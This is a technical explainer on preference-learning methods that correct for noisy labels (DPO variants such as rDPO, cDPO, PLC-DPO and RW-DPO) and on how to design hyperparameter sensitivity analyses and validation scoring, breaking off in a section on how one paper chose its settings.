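# Testing whether gains from noise-robust preference learning survive changes of hyperparameters

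## Noisy preference labels, the methods that correct for them, and what a sensitivity analysis is

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and training then makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. The prompt, its two responses and the mark form a preference pair. The marks are not fully reliable, because people misread and guess, and models often favour long or confident answers.

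Some preference labels are wrong. Since 2023, researchers have published many training methods meant to be less affected by these errors than the standard method. Nearly all of them add hyperparameters, which are numbers set before training starts. A hyperparameter sensitivity analysis tests whether a method keeps its advantage when those numbers change.

### One pair in numbers

Most of the field starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a hidden quality score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

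P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Older pipelines train a separate reward model to estimate the scores and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and reads the score off the language model itself. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model π_ref. For a pair with a chosen and a rejected response, the margin m and the loss ℓ are

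m = β · ( log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

ℓ(m) = −log σ(m)

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, and after some training the model gives both −116. The chosen response has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 6, so the log-ratios differ by 10. With β = 0.1 the margin is 1, σ(1) is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. At the start of training every margin was 0 and every loss 0.693. The loss has fallen even though the trained model gives the two responses equal probability, because DPO measures only changes relative to the reference model.

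With the same log-probabilities, β = 0.01 gives a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, so almost all the training on this pair remains. At β = 0.5 the margin is 5 and the loss is 0.007, so training on this pair is nearly finished. To reach a margin of 1, the log-ratios must differ by 100 at β = 0.01 but by only 2 at β = 0.5. A small β therefore lets the model move far from its reference. This fits the reinforcement-learning objective behind DPO, in which β multiplies a penalty on the distance from the reference model (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*).

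DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. The weight is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.73 at −1 and 0.95 at −3, so pairs whose labels contradict the model's preference get the most weight. This is sensible if the labels are right, but if the model has already learned enough to contradict a wrong label, the weighting amplifies the mistake. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this criticism of DPO in *ROPO*.

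### Random flips, biased flips and ties

In the simplest noise model, each label is flipped with probability ρ, the flip rate, regardless of what the responses contain. A true preference probability p then appears in the data as (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p). At ρ = 0.2, the 73% in the worked pair becomes 64%, and a perfect DPO fit would give a margin of 0.57 instead of 1. As long as ρ is below one half, the probability stays on the same side of 50%, so with enough data random flips weaken a preference but do not reverse it.

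Flips that depend on a feature of the responses can bias what the model learns. If annotators mark the worse response as better whenever it is longer, the errors all favor length, more data does not correct them, and the model learns to pad its responses. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such flips can move plain DPO away from the true direction even when they affect only a minority of pairs, so they are a harder test than random flips.

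Ties are a different problem from flipped labels, because neither label is correct when two responses are equally good. An annotator who has to choose one chooses arbitrarily. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model uncertainty near ties by having the label favor the better response with probability σ(d/ω), where d is the true difference in reward and ω is the annotator's uncertainty. At ω = 1, the label is wrong 27% of the time for d = 1 and 5% of the time for d = 3. Errors are therefore more common when the responses are close in quality, which is where they probably matter least.

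Nobody knows ρ for a real dataset. Papers still repeat a range of 20 to 40% noisy pairs, which comes from work published in 2024 or earlier. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) opens with it. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) provides a newer figure. It compared the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, with the output of an independent reward model, which disagreed with the label on 22.9% of them. The reward model makes mistakes too, so this is not the rate of label errors. Experimenters who want a known ρ flip labels themselves, but they add those flips to whatever noise the data already had.

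### What flips cost

Im and Li used the Anthropic Evaluations data, a 2022 collection of statements grouped by the behaviour they express, because they wanted a dataset that was fairly clean to begin with. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, and averaged ten runs at each rate. They measured accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model has a positive margin.

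How fast the accuracy fell depended on the behaviour. For "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's internal representations of positive and negative examples lie far apart, it dropped only at high flip rates. It began to fall at much lower rates for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the representations lie closer together. Im and Li also found that, as one would expect, an instruction-tuned 8B model was the most robust and a 3B model the least. Their theory suggests that on poorly separated data the number of pairs needed to stay robust grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is a factor of about 6 at 30% flips and 25 at 40%.

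Researchers use a win rate to measure whether the trained model writes better answers, because accuracy on labelled pairs does not measure this. The trained model and an opponent model each answer a fixed list of prompts, and a judge model evaluates both answers to each prompt. The judge can be a reward model that scores the answers separately, with the higher score winning, or a chat model that compares the two. Ties commonly count as half a win. For example, 1,050 wins, 40 ties and 910 losses over 2,000 prompts give a win rate of 53.5%, where 50% means the two models are even.

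Luo and colleagues measured win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds per flip rate. DPO's win rate was 50.0% with no flips, 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Wang and colleagues used a weaker opponent, the model before preference learning, and GPT-5 as the judge. On dialogue data with Llama-3.2-3B, their DPO win rates were 85.4%, 80.4% and 69.8% at 0, 20 and 40% added flips. The win rates can't be compared between the two experiments because the opponents differ, but in both, each added flip lowers the win rate more as flips accumulate. In 2024, Liang and colleagues repeated an older warning that ten more points of noise may cut DPO's win rate by 30%. The largest drop over ten points in Luo and colleagues' experiment, from 20 to 30% flips,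 was a relative drop of 17%.

The choice of judge also matters. Cho and colleagues scored most of their runs with an open reward model and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge a smaller sample. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, their method scored 61.4 with the reward model, and ROPO, a rival method, scored 58.9. With Claude as judge, on 200 prompts, the scores were 56.75 and 56.50, a difference equivalent to half a prompt.

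### Corrections that assume a flip rate

The oldest corrections apply a single assumed flip rate, ε, to every pair. They all combine ℓ(m), the loss with the label as given, and ℓ(−m), the loss with the label reversed. For the worked pair, these are 0.313 and 1.313. ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) always equals m, which simplifies the arithmetic.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing:

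cDPO loss = (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + ε·m

The loss reaches its minimum where σ(m) = 1 − ε, which is a margin of 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 0.85 for ε = 0.3. It pushes larger margins back down whether or not the label was right, which limits the model's confidence.

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues in 2024, subtracts where cDPO adds:

rDPO loss = ( (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m) )/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − m·ε/(1 − 2ε)

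At ε = 0.1, the rDPO loss on the worked pair is (0.9 × 0.313 − 0.1 × 1.313)/0.8 = 0.188. At ε = 0.3, it is (0.7 × 0.313 − 0.3 × 1.313)/0.4 = −0.437. The loss on a single pair can be negative because the correction is meant to hold on average. If the same pair had its label reversed, its loss at ε = 0.3 would be 2.063. When 30% of labels are flipped, the expected loss is therefore 0.7 × (−0.437) + 0.3 × 2.063 = 0.313, which equals the loss on the clean label. The correction is unbiased in this sense only when ε equals the true flip rate ρ.

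The price is variance. The table follows the worked pair as ε approaches one half.

| ε | cDPO loss, correct label | rDPO loss, correct label | rDPO loss, reversed label | Gap between the two rDPO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.413 | 0.188 | 1.438 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.613 | −0.437 | 2.063 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.763 | −4.187 | 5.813 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.803 | −24.187 | 25.813 | 50 |

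At ε = 0.49, flipping one label changes the rDPO loss 50 times as much as the DPO loss, and at ε = 0.5 the rDPO formula divides by zero. DPO's gradient with respect to a pair's margin approaches zero as the margin grows, but the size of rDPO's gradient never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.75 at 0.3 and 4.5 at 0.45. With unlimited data, similar pairs with flipped labels would balance this by pushing the margin the other way. In a finite dataset each pair usually has only one label, and a large model can keep increasing that pair's margin without limit.

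The unbiased DPO (UDPO) loss of Wang and colleagues uses the same assumption but is more stable. Up to a constant, it equals the exact negative log-likelihood of the observed label under random flips, −log( (1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m) ). It does not diverge as ε approaches one half, and its gradient vanishes for pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen ε can make cDPO or rDPO worse than plain DPO. Even the right ε may not fully correct for the noise. When Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true flip rate, rDPO recovered part of the performance DPO lost to the noise, scoring 49.4, 46.6 and 40.0 at 10, 20 and 30% flips. cDPO scored 43.9, 36.6 and 29.9, below DPO every time. The Llama-3.2-3B averages in the other experiment are in the same order, with cDPO at 70.7, DPO at 71.4 and rDPO at 84.7.

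Cho and colleagues also report a baseline called rDPO, but the paper they cite for it is about controlling response length, so their rDPO results may be for a different loss with the same name.

### Corrections that look at the pairs

Dr. DPO needs no assumed flip rate. Wu and colleagues replace the average loss with

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ · log( mean over pairs of exp(−ℓ(m)/β′) )

The gradient then multiplies each pair's usual DPO term by a weight proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′). For two pairs with margins 1 and −1, the weights split 73 to 27 at β′ = 1, 88 to 12 at β′ = 0.5, and 62 to 38 at β′ = 2. A very large β′ gives equal weights, which is DPO again. The method's name is slightly misleading, because distributionally robust optimization normally means training against the least favourable reweighting of the data, whereas this formula moves weight toward the pairs whose labels best match the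 model's current preferences. Dr. DPO still did well in the tests by Wang and colleagues, falling from 88.2 to 81.6 on the dialogue data where DPO fell from 85.4 to 69.8.

ROPO alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and removing the pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues argue that this special loss is necessary because DPO's own loss separates clean from flipped pairs poorly until training has almost converged. With 30% flips and pairs whose true preference probability is 60%, the model's probabilities would have to be within 4 percentage points of their final values before the ranking by loss became reliable. ROPO adds two main settings, the share of pairs to remove and a constant α that controls how strongly the loss reduces the weight of pairs whose labels contradict the model's preferences. Liang and colleagues write the removed share as ρ, which is easy to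 mistake for the flip rate, but the two need not be equal.

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) keeps every pair and adjusts the loss for each one. At each step it standardizes the pair's margin using running averages of the mean and variance. A strongly positive value is evidence that the label is clean, a strongly negative value that it is flipped, and a value near zero that the pair is a tie. The method gives these three possibilities weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix normal DPO, reversed DPO and a term that discourages any large margin. Because margins are not very informative early in training, the method starts as plain DPO. Later, it applies less correction to pairs for which no possibility clearly stands out. The method has at least six settings: two temperatures, a maximum correction strength, a confidence exponent, the decay of the running averages and the length of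 the warm-up. Cho and colleagues retrained the model with each of the six varied in turn.

RW-DPO (reliability-weighted) gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and learns it together with the model. If the model assigns probability p to the labelled direction, the likelihood of the label becomes w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p). At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 it trains in reverse. A penalty holds w at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. The method has two settings. The cut c sets how far below zero the standardized margin must fall before the weight drops. The saturation weight sets the level below which the next update reverses the pair outright. In the language-model runs, Luo and colleagues used values that lead to down-weighting rather than reversal. This was prudent because the method flagged only 30 to 31% of the flipped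 pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the clean ones.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both assess labels using the margins of the model being trained, so anything that changes those margins, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, can change which labels they correct.

### Sensitivity analysis, ablation and noise test

The gain of a method is its score minus the score of the baseline, usually DPO, under stated conditions. At ρ = 0.2, RW-DPO scored 53.7 and DPO scored 41.7, a gain of 12.0 points. That gain was measured in one configuration (a complete choice of settings), which includes β = 0.01, two epochs and c = 0.85. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers keep the data, the base model and the judge fixed, retrain under other configurations, and report how the gain changes. Repeated runs with different seeds show how much of that change is due to chance.

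An ablation removes part of a method. When Cho and colleagues removed the flip verdict from PLC-DPO, its average win rate against DPO over four prompt sets fell from 59.0 to 51.6. Without the warm-up and the confidence gate, it fell to 48.9, below parity. Without the tie verdict, it fell only to 57.6. These results are good evidence about which parts matter, but they do not show what happens if a temperature is off by a factor of two. Ablation and sensitivity analysis can overlap at the ends of a hyperparameter's range, because rDPO with ε = 0 is DPO, and so is PLC-DPO with a maximum correction strength of 0.

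A noise-robustness test changes the data but keeps the configuration fixed. For example, PLC-DPO, trained with a single recipe, scored 66.9, 65.6, 71.3 and 61.9 on the Vicuna prompts at flip rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30%. Papers often present such a table as proof of general robustness, even though every score in it comes from the same settings.

Noise tests and sensitivity analyses are most likely to be confused when the hyperparameter is itself a noise rate. Training rDPO with ε = 0.2 on datasets with 10, 20 and 30% flips is a noise test, while training it with ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on one dataset with 20% flips is a sensitivity analysis. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, ε equals the flip rate ρ in every rDPO and cDPO run, so the results don't show how much a wrong ε hurts performance. On real data ρ is unknown, so users of either method have to guess ε.

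## Stating the claim and listing the settings to vary

Users who have to guess ε want to know how much a bad guess hurts performance. Papers often report that the gain is "robust to hyperparameters", which can mean that the gain stays positive at every tested value, that it stays about the same size, that the methods keep the same ranking, or that a user who can do only a few training runs still gets the gain.

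One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. The invented table below gives win rates against one fixed opponent for DPO, an older competing method R and three new methods, at five learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights). For now, we assume that the scores are not affected by chance.

| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁶) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
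|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44 | 50 | 52 | 48 | 40 |
| R | 45 | 51 | 53 | 49 | 46 |
| A | 46 | 52 | 54 | 50 | 52 |
| B | 48 | 54 | 56 | 52 | 44 |
| C | 50 | 56 | 58 | 54 | 32 |

Method A beats DPO at every learning rate, and the order A, R, DPO never changes. However, the size of A's gain does change, from 2 points at four learning rates to 12 at the highest, where DPO has collapsed. B gains exactly 4 points over DPO at every rate but falls behind R at the highest. C loses to DPO by 8 points at the highest rate, so the sign and size of its gain and its place in the order all change.

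Suppose a user tries two of the five learning rates at random and keeps the better run. Across the ten possible pairs of rates, C always gains 6 points over DPO and B always gains 4, while A gains 2 in eight pairs and averages 2.8 over all ten. C is the best choice for this user, although it fails the other three tests. With a single run at a random rate, the average gains are 4.0 for A, 4.0 for B and 3.2 for C, so a claim about small budgets needs to state the budget.

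Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the sign of the gain is stable, experimenters train DPO and the new method at every value and report the smallest gain. A clear loss to DPO at any value refutes the claim. To show that the size is stable, they also need a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 2 points, and more repeated runs, because comparing two gains involves four noisy scores. To show that the order of the methods is stable, they have to retrain every rival at every value. To test the small-budget claim, they state the search range, the number of tries and the rule for picking a winner. They can then resample stored runs, as in the calculation above, without training anything new.

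Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, provide a real case in which the sign held but the size did not. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. It scores each response by a, its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and asks the chosen response to lead by a target margin γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ( β · (a_chosen − a_rejected) − γ )

SimPO has the best-documented search ranges in the field, though it is not a correction for wrong labels. On Mistral-7B-Base, with γ tuned to 1.6, it scored 21.5 against DPO's 15.1 on AlpacaEval 2, using a win rate adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. With γ = 0 it scored 16.8, which cut its lead from 6.4 points to 1.7. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, tuned SimPO tied with DPO at 7.3, but SimPO with γ = 0 scored 6.9. That deficit is weak evidence, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions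 and Meng and colleagues suspect that small differences on it are random.

### Three groups of settings

Some settings of the new methods have no counterpart in DPO: ε in cDPO and rDPO, β′ in Dr. DPO, the removed share and α in ROPO, the temperatures in PLC-DPO, and the cut c in RW-DPO.

Both sides of the comparison have other settings, including β, the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the batch size (pairs per weight update). Many experimenters train small add-on matrices, called adapters, instead of the full model, and the adapter rank sets their size.

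The remaining settings concern the evaluation: the judge, the decoding (how the model samples its answers, mainly the sampling temperature) and the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model that the experimenter scores). Varying them takes little compute because the experimenter only has to generate or judge answers again, without retraining a model.

Most of the temptation is to sweep the first group and stop. Written out, the gain is

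gain(own, shared) = score of new method(own, shared) − score of DPO(shared)

If only the method's own settings change, the DPO score in the comparison comes from a single configuration. The sweep then measures how the new method varies, and any fault in that DPO run affects every point on the curve. Suppose a sweep fixes the learning rate at 10 × 10⁻⁶ and varies only method A's own settings, which hardly matter. It will show a gain of about 12 points at every value, but anyone who trains DPO at a sensible learning rate will get a gain of only 2.

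In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied β for DPO on Mistral-7B-Base and scored the results on MT-Bench. DPO did reasonably well at β = 0.01 and much worse at every other value they tried, in some cases worse than the model before preference learning. If a new method beat DPO at β = 0.1 on this model, the gain might only reflect a bad choice of β for DPO.

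Two methods can use the same symbol for different settings. In DPO, β multiplies summed log-probabilities, while in SimPO it multiplies per-token averages. For 200-token responses, β = 2 in SimPO gives the summed log-probability the same weight as β = 0.01 in DPO, so each method needs its own range. Corrections built on DPO's loss, such as rDPO and PLC-DPO, keep DPO's meaning of β and can share its range.

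Evaluation settings can also move the apparent optimum. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended SimPO with a setting α that adapts the target margin to each pair. As α increased, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but the style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, rose and then fell. Choosing α using only one of these benchmarks would therefore give the wrong value for the other. Meng and colleagues handled decoding more carefully than most. For one of their Llama 3 models, they chose the best of five sampling temperatures using DPO and applied it to every method, so any bias would favour DPO, the baseline.

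### The flip rate is a condition of the test

The flip rate ρ is a property of the data, like the language of the prompts. Users do not choose how many of their labels are wrong, so ρ does not belong in any of these groups. A report should give a separate sensitivity result for each flip rate, such as "at ρ = 0.2, the gain stayed between these two values". Averaging over flip rates could hide the fact that a method helps at 40% flips but hurts at 5%.

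The assumed flip rate ε is a setting, and even an experimenter who adds the flips may not know its correct value. If a dataset already contains a share a of random flips and the experimenter flips a further share b at random, the total is a + b − 2ab, because some labels flip twice and end up right. With 10% already flipped and 20% added, the total is 26%, so ε = 0.2 is below the true rate. A sweep of ε should include values well above and below the added rate.

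### Choosing the values

Settings that multiply something (the learning rate, β, β′ and temperatures) should be varied by equal ratios. For β, five such values from 0.01 to 1 are 0.01, 0.032, 0.1, 0.32 and 1. Equal steps would give 0.01, 0.26, 0.51, 0.75 and 1, with no value between 0.01 and 0.26, where most DPO users set β. Equal steps suit settings that add or count something, such as γ, the share of pairs to remove or the number of epochs.

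Choosing values for the assumed flip rate ε in rDPO takes more thought, because its effect on the loss grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), so equal steps in ε have unequal effects. With the values 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, 1/(1 − 2ε) doubles at each step.

Experimenters should justify the endpoints in writing before they see any results. They can base them on values used in earlier papers, values a user might plausibly pick, or the setting where the method becomes its baseline. The last is particularly useful because the gain there is known in advance. At ε = 0, rDPO is DPO, so its gain has to be zero apart from chance, and a larger gap points to a difference between the two training scripts. A method that includes its baseline as a setting also cannot have a constant nonzero gain over its whole range, so anyone who claims that the gain is stable in size has to state how far from that setting the stable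 range starts.

From there the experimenter widens the range by the same ratio each time, until performance breaks on both sides or the setting reaches a natural limit such as ε = 0.5. The experimenter should define "breaks" in advance, for example as a score below that of the model before preference learning. For shared settings, the range should cover the breaking points of both DPO and the new method, since a range centred on the new method's optimum could miss DPO's. The resulting working range, such as "from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶", is more useful to a user than the word "robust". Widening the range in response to results is legitimate if the rule for doing so was set beforehand and the report includes every run.

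### How narrow ranges make a method look robust

All the problems in the invented table come from its last column. Without that column, A, B and C gain exactly 2, 4 and 6 points at every remaining learning rate, and the order of the methods never changes.

Smooth curves are also flat near their tops. Suppose a score falls in proportion to the square of the logarithmic distance between a setting and its best value, and being off by a factor of 10 lowers the score by 10 points. Being off by a factor of 2 then lowers it by 0.9 points, and being off by a factor of 1.25 lowers it by 0.09, which no ordinary evaluation could detect.

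That last factor is the full width of the range that Meng and colleagues searched for SimPO's β. The table compares their lists with three later ones, including the one in *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Year | β for DPO | β for SimPO | γ for SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 2024 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 2.0, 2.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2025 | the same | 2.0, 2.5 | the same |
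| Wu and colleagues (AlphaDPO) | 2025 | the same | 2, 4, 6, 8 | the same |
| Liao and colleagues | 2026 | the same | 2, 4, 6, 8 | the same |

DPO's list has not changed in two years. SimPO's β went from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 4, and there was reason to go further, because Meng and colleagues mention in a footnote that β = 10 did better in some cases. (The lists also differ in length, 3 combinations for DPO and 12 for SimPO in 2024, which is a separate problem of fairness to the baseline.)

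A best value at the end of a search range suggests that the range is too short. In the four model settings of the 2024 SimPO work, the chosen values of γ were 1.6, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.4, which include both ends of the list searched. The chosen learning rates also included both ends of their list, which ran from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. The search tried only two values of β, so every choice was at an end. The best values may therefore lie outside these lists, and the searches don't show at which settings SimPO fails, though this doesn't make its scores wrong.

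A published range of hyperparameter values does not prove that the search was run. Xiao and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both write that they tuned their baselines, yet their AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO and SimPO match the 2024 scores to the decimal in all four model settings. They most likely reused the old scores, and if so, the wider β range of 2026 had no effect on SimPO's result. In the AlphaDPO paper, Wu and colleagues list 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as the values of γ for their own method, but they used 0.15, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. A sensitivity analysis should publish the score of every configuration so that readers can see which ones were run.

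### Methods advertised as having no hyperparameters

One response to all this is to remove the settings. Xiao and colleagues describe SimPER as free of hyperparameters. Its loss uses the same per-token averages as SimPO:

SimPER loss = −exp(a_chosen) + exp(a_rejected)

The exponential of a is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so training raises the typical token probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. In the earlier example, the chosen response has a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. If both are 100 tokens long, the loss starts at −0.301 + 0.333 = 0.032 and reaches 0 when the model gives both a log-probability of −116. The loss has no β or γ and doesn't use a reference model.

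Xiao and colleagues count one hyperparameter for DPO, two for SimPO and none for SimPER, but they count only those in the loss. Training with SimPER still involves many other settings. They searched four learning rates for it, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, as they say they did for the baselines. They took the batch size of 128, the single epoch and the sampling temperatures from SimPO. SimPO's designers had chosen the batch size and number of epochs after trying batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs.

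The loss itself also contains a fixed choice. SimPER uses exp(a), which is exp(b · a) with b = 1. Removing a setting from the user's control fixes its value, and whether that value suits other data still has to be tested. This matters for noise-robust methods because a constant that suits one flip rate may not suit another.

SimPER offers some support for the small-budget claim. With a search over only four learning rates, it beat SimPO's published scores by 0.9 to 5.7 points on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate, although SimPO's search had covered up to 48 combinations of β, γ and learning rate. But SimPER's scores still come from a search over learning rates, so a user cannot use them to predict the result of a single run.

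Liao and colleagues make a weaker version of the same claim for RMiPO, which adapts γ to each pair. They write that only the learning rate needs tuning, but RMiPO fixes β at 2.0 and keeps γ between 0.3 and 1.6. Those limits are the lowest and highest γ values in SimPO's 2024 list, and RMiPO's tests use the same model families as SimPO's and one of the same training datasets. RMiPO needs little tuning in these tests partly because Meng and colleagues had already done it for SimPO. Liao and colleagues concede that RMiPO works only if β is in a reasonable range. A sensitivity analysis of RMiPO would therefore vary β and both limits of γ, as well as the learning rate.

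## Choosing a score when the validation labels are noisy too

To rank the runs in a hyperparameter search, researchers usually hold back some preference pairs as a validation set and keep the configuration that does best on them. They then report its result on a separate test set. But the validation labels come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. Clean labels would require new manual labelling, so *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) treats a noisy validation set as typically the only option.

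### Accuracy under random flips

Suppose a model orders a share a of the validation pairs correctly, and each label is wrong with probability ρ regardless of what the pair contains. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = (1 − ρ)·a + ρ·(1 − a) = (1 − 2ρ)·a + ρ

At ρ = 0.3, the expected accuracy on the noisy labels is 0.4a + 0.3, where a is the clean accuracy. A model with a clean accuracy of 70% is expected to score 58%, and one with 65% is expected to score 56%. The better model stays ahead in expectation for any ρ below one half, so the experimenter doesn't need to know ρ to rank the two. However, at ρ = 0.3 the expected lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.

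A smaller lead takes more pairs to detect. When two models are scored on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores, and flipping labels doesn't change which pairs those are. The random error in the difference therefore stays about the same, while the difference itself is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. The number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 6.25 at a flip rate of ρ = 0.3.

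For example, suppose the models disagree on 20% of pairs and the better one leads by 2 points. The experimenter needs about 2,000 pairs with clean labels for that lead to equal two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the random error), or 12,500 pairs if 30% of the labels are flipped. The UltraFeedback test split has only 2,000 pairs, enough that the worse model comes out ahead about 2% of the time with clean labels, but 21% of the time with 30% flipped.

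Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related result for classifiers with any number of classes. If label errors depend only on the true class, and the true class is always the most likely label, a perfect classifier also has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels. They concluded that a small noisy validation set is reliable. In their example, accuracy measured on 1,000 samples overstates the long-run accuracy on noisy labels by at most 4.8 points, with 99% probability. But when 30% of labels are flipped, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 12 points of clean accuracy, and most searches need to detect smaller differences than that.

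### When the flips have a pattern

The formula fails if the flip rate varies from pair to pair. A pair x with flip rate ρ(x) contributes to the measured accuracy with weight 1 − 2ρ(x), so correct predictions raise the measured accuracy most on pairs with reliable labels.

In an invented dataset, the better response is the longer one in 60% of pairs and the shorter one in 40%. Annotators favor longer responses. They label every pair correctly when the longer response is better but mislabel 40% of pairs when the shorter one is better, so 16% of all labels are wrong. Model J is equally accurate on both kinds of pairs, while model L has mostly learned to prefer long responses.

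| Accuracy (%) | Better response longer | Better response shorter | All pairs, clean labels | 16% random flips | 16% flips from length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 75 | 75 | 75.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| L | 90 | 30 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 72.4 |

L is 9 points worse than J but scores 5.4 points higher on the biased labels, even though most labels of each kind are right. More validation pairs would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong choice. Biased validation labels are particularly bad for testing noise-robust methods, because they lower the score of a configuration that ignores the annotators' bias.

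In older work on classifiers, noisy validation labels sometimes ranked models in the wrong order. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), 40% of the labels in an image dataset were wrong, with errors that depended on the image, and selecting by the noisy validation labels would have picked the worst model. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) measured how much accuracy is lost by selecting with noisy labels in 18 collections of image and text models. The chosen model was between 1 and 16 points less accurate than the best one, with a median of 3.7. Accuracy on noisy labels can still be useful. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) found that it rose with clean test accuracy and used it to choose between methods.

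### Log-loss rewards fitting the noise

Log-loss, the average of ℓ(m) over the validation pairs, uses the size of each margin as well as its sign, which is useful when the labels are clean. When they are noisy, the model that best predicts the labels, errors included, has the lowest expected log-loss. DPO minimizes the same quantity on the training pairs. Unless overfitting is the main problem, a search that uses noisy log-loss will therefore tend to choose DPO, or settings that make the new method behave like DPO.

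Suppose the clean label favours the better response in 95% of cases. Flipping 30% of the labels at random lowers this to 68%. Three models prefer the better response in every pair, so their accuracy is identical, but they give it probabilities of 68%, 95% and 99.75%. The table shows their expected log-loss and a corrected version that uses the rDPO formula as a validation score.

| Model's probability | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Corrected, ε = 0.2 | Corrected, ε = 0.3 | Corrected, ε = 0.4 |
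|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.423 | 0.627 | 0.536 | 0.423 | 0.084 |
| 95% | 0.199 | 0.994 | 0.640 | 0.199 | −1.126 |
| 99.75% | 0.302 | 1.922 | 1.202 | 0.302 | −2.398 |

On noisy labels, the 68% model scores best. The 95% model, which predicts the true probability, does worse than a model that always answers 50%, which scores 0.693. Correcting with ε = 0.3 recovers the clean-label scores on average. With ε = 0.2, the 68% model still scores best, and with ε = 0.4, the overconfident model does.

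So the repair works only if the experimenter knows the flip rate fairly well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. But Im and Li cite an estimate of 25 to 30% for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about dialogue. In the example above, a guess of 0.2 was too low. The experimenter also has to score every run with the same ε. If each rDPO run were scored with its own training value, the runs with the largest ε could score best just because their formula produces more negative numbers.

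### How Luo and colleagues chose the settings of RW-DPO

Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO in simulations and on a language model. In the simulations, a pair's true margin was a linear function of its features, so they could compare the estimated coefficients with the true ones. They set aside 20% of the pairs with unflipped labels and chose each method's constants by log-loss on those pairs. This gave all the methods the same advantage, but a practitioner with noisy data may not have clean labels for validation.

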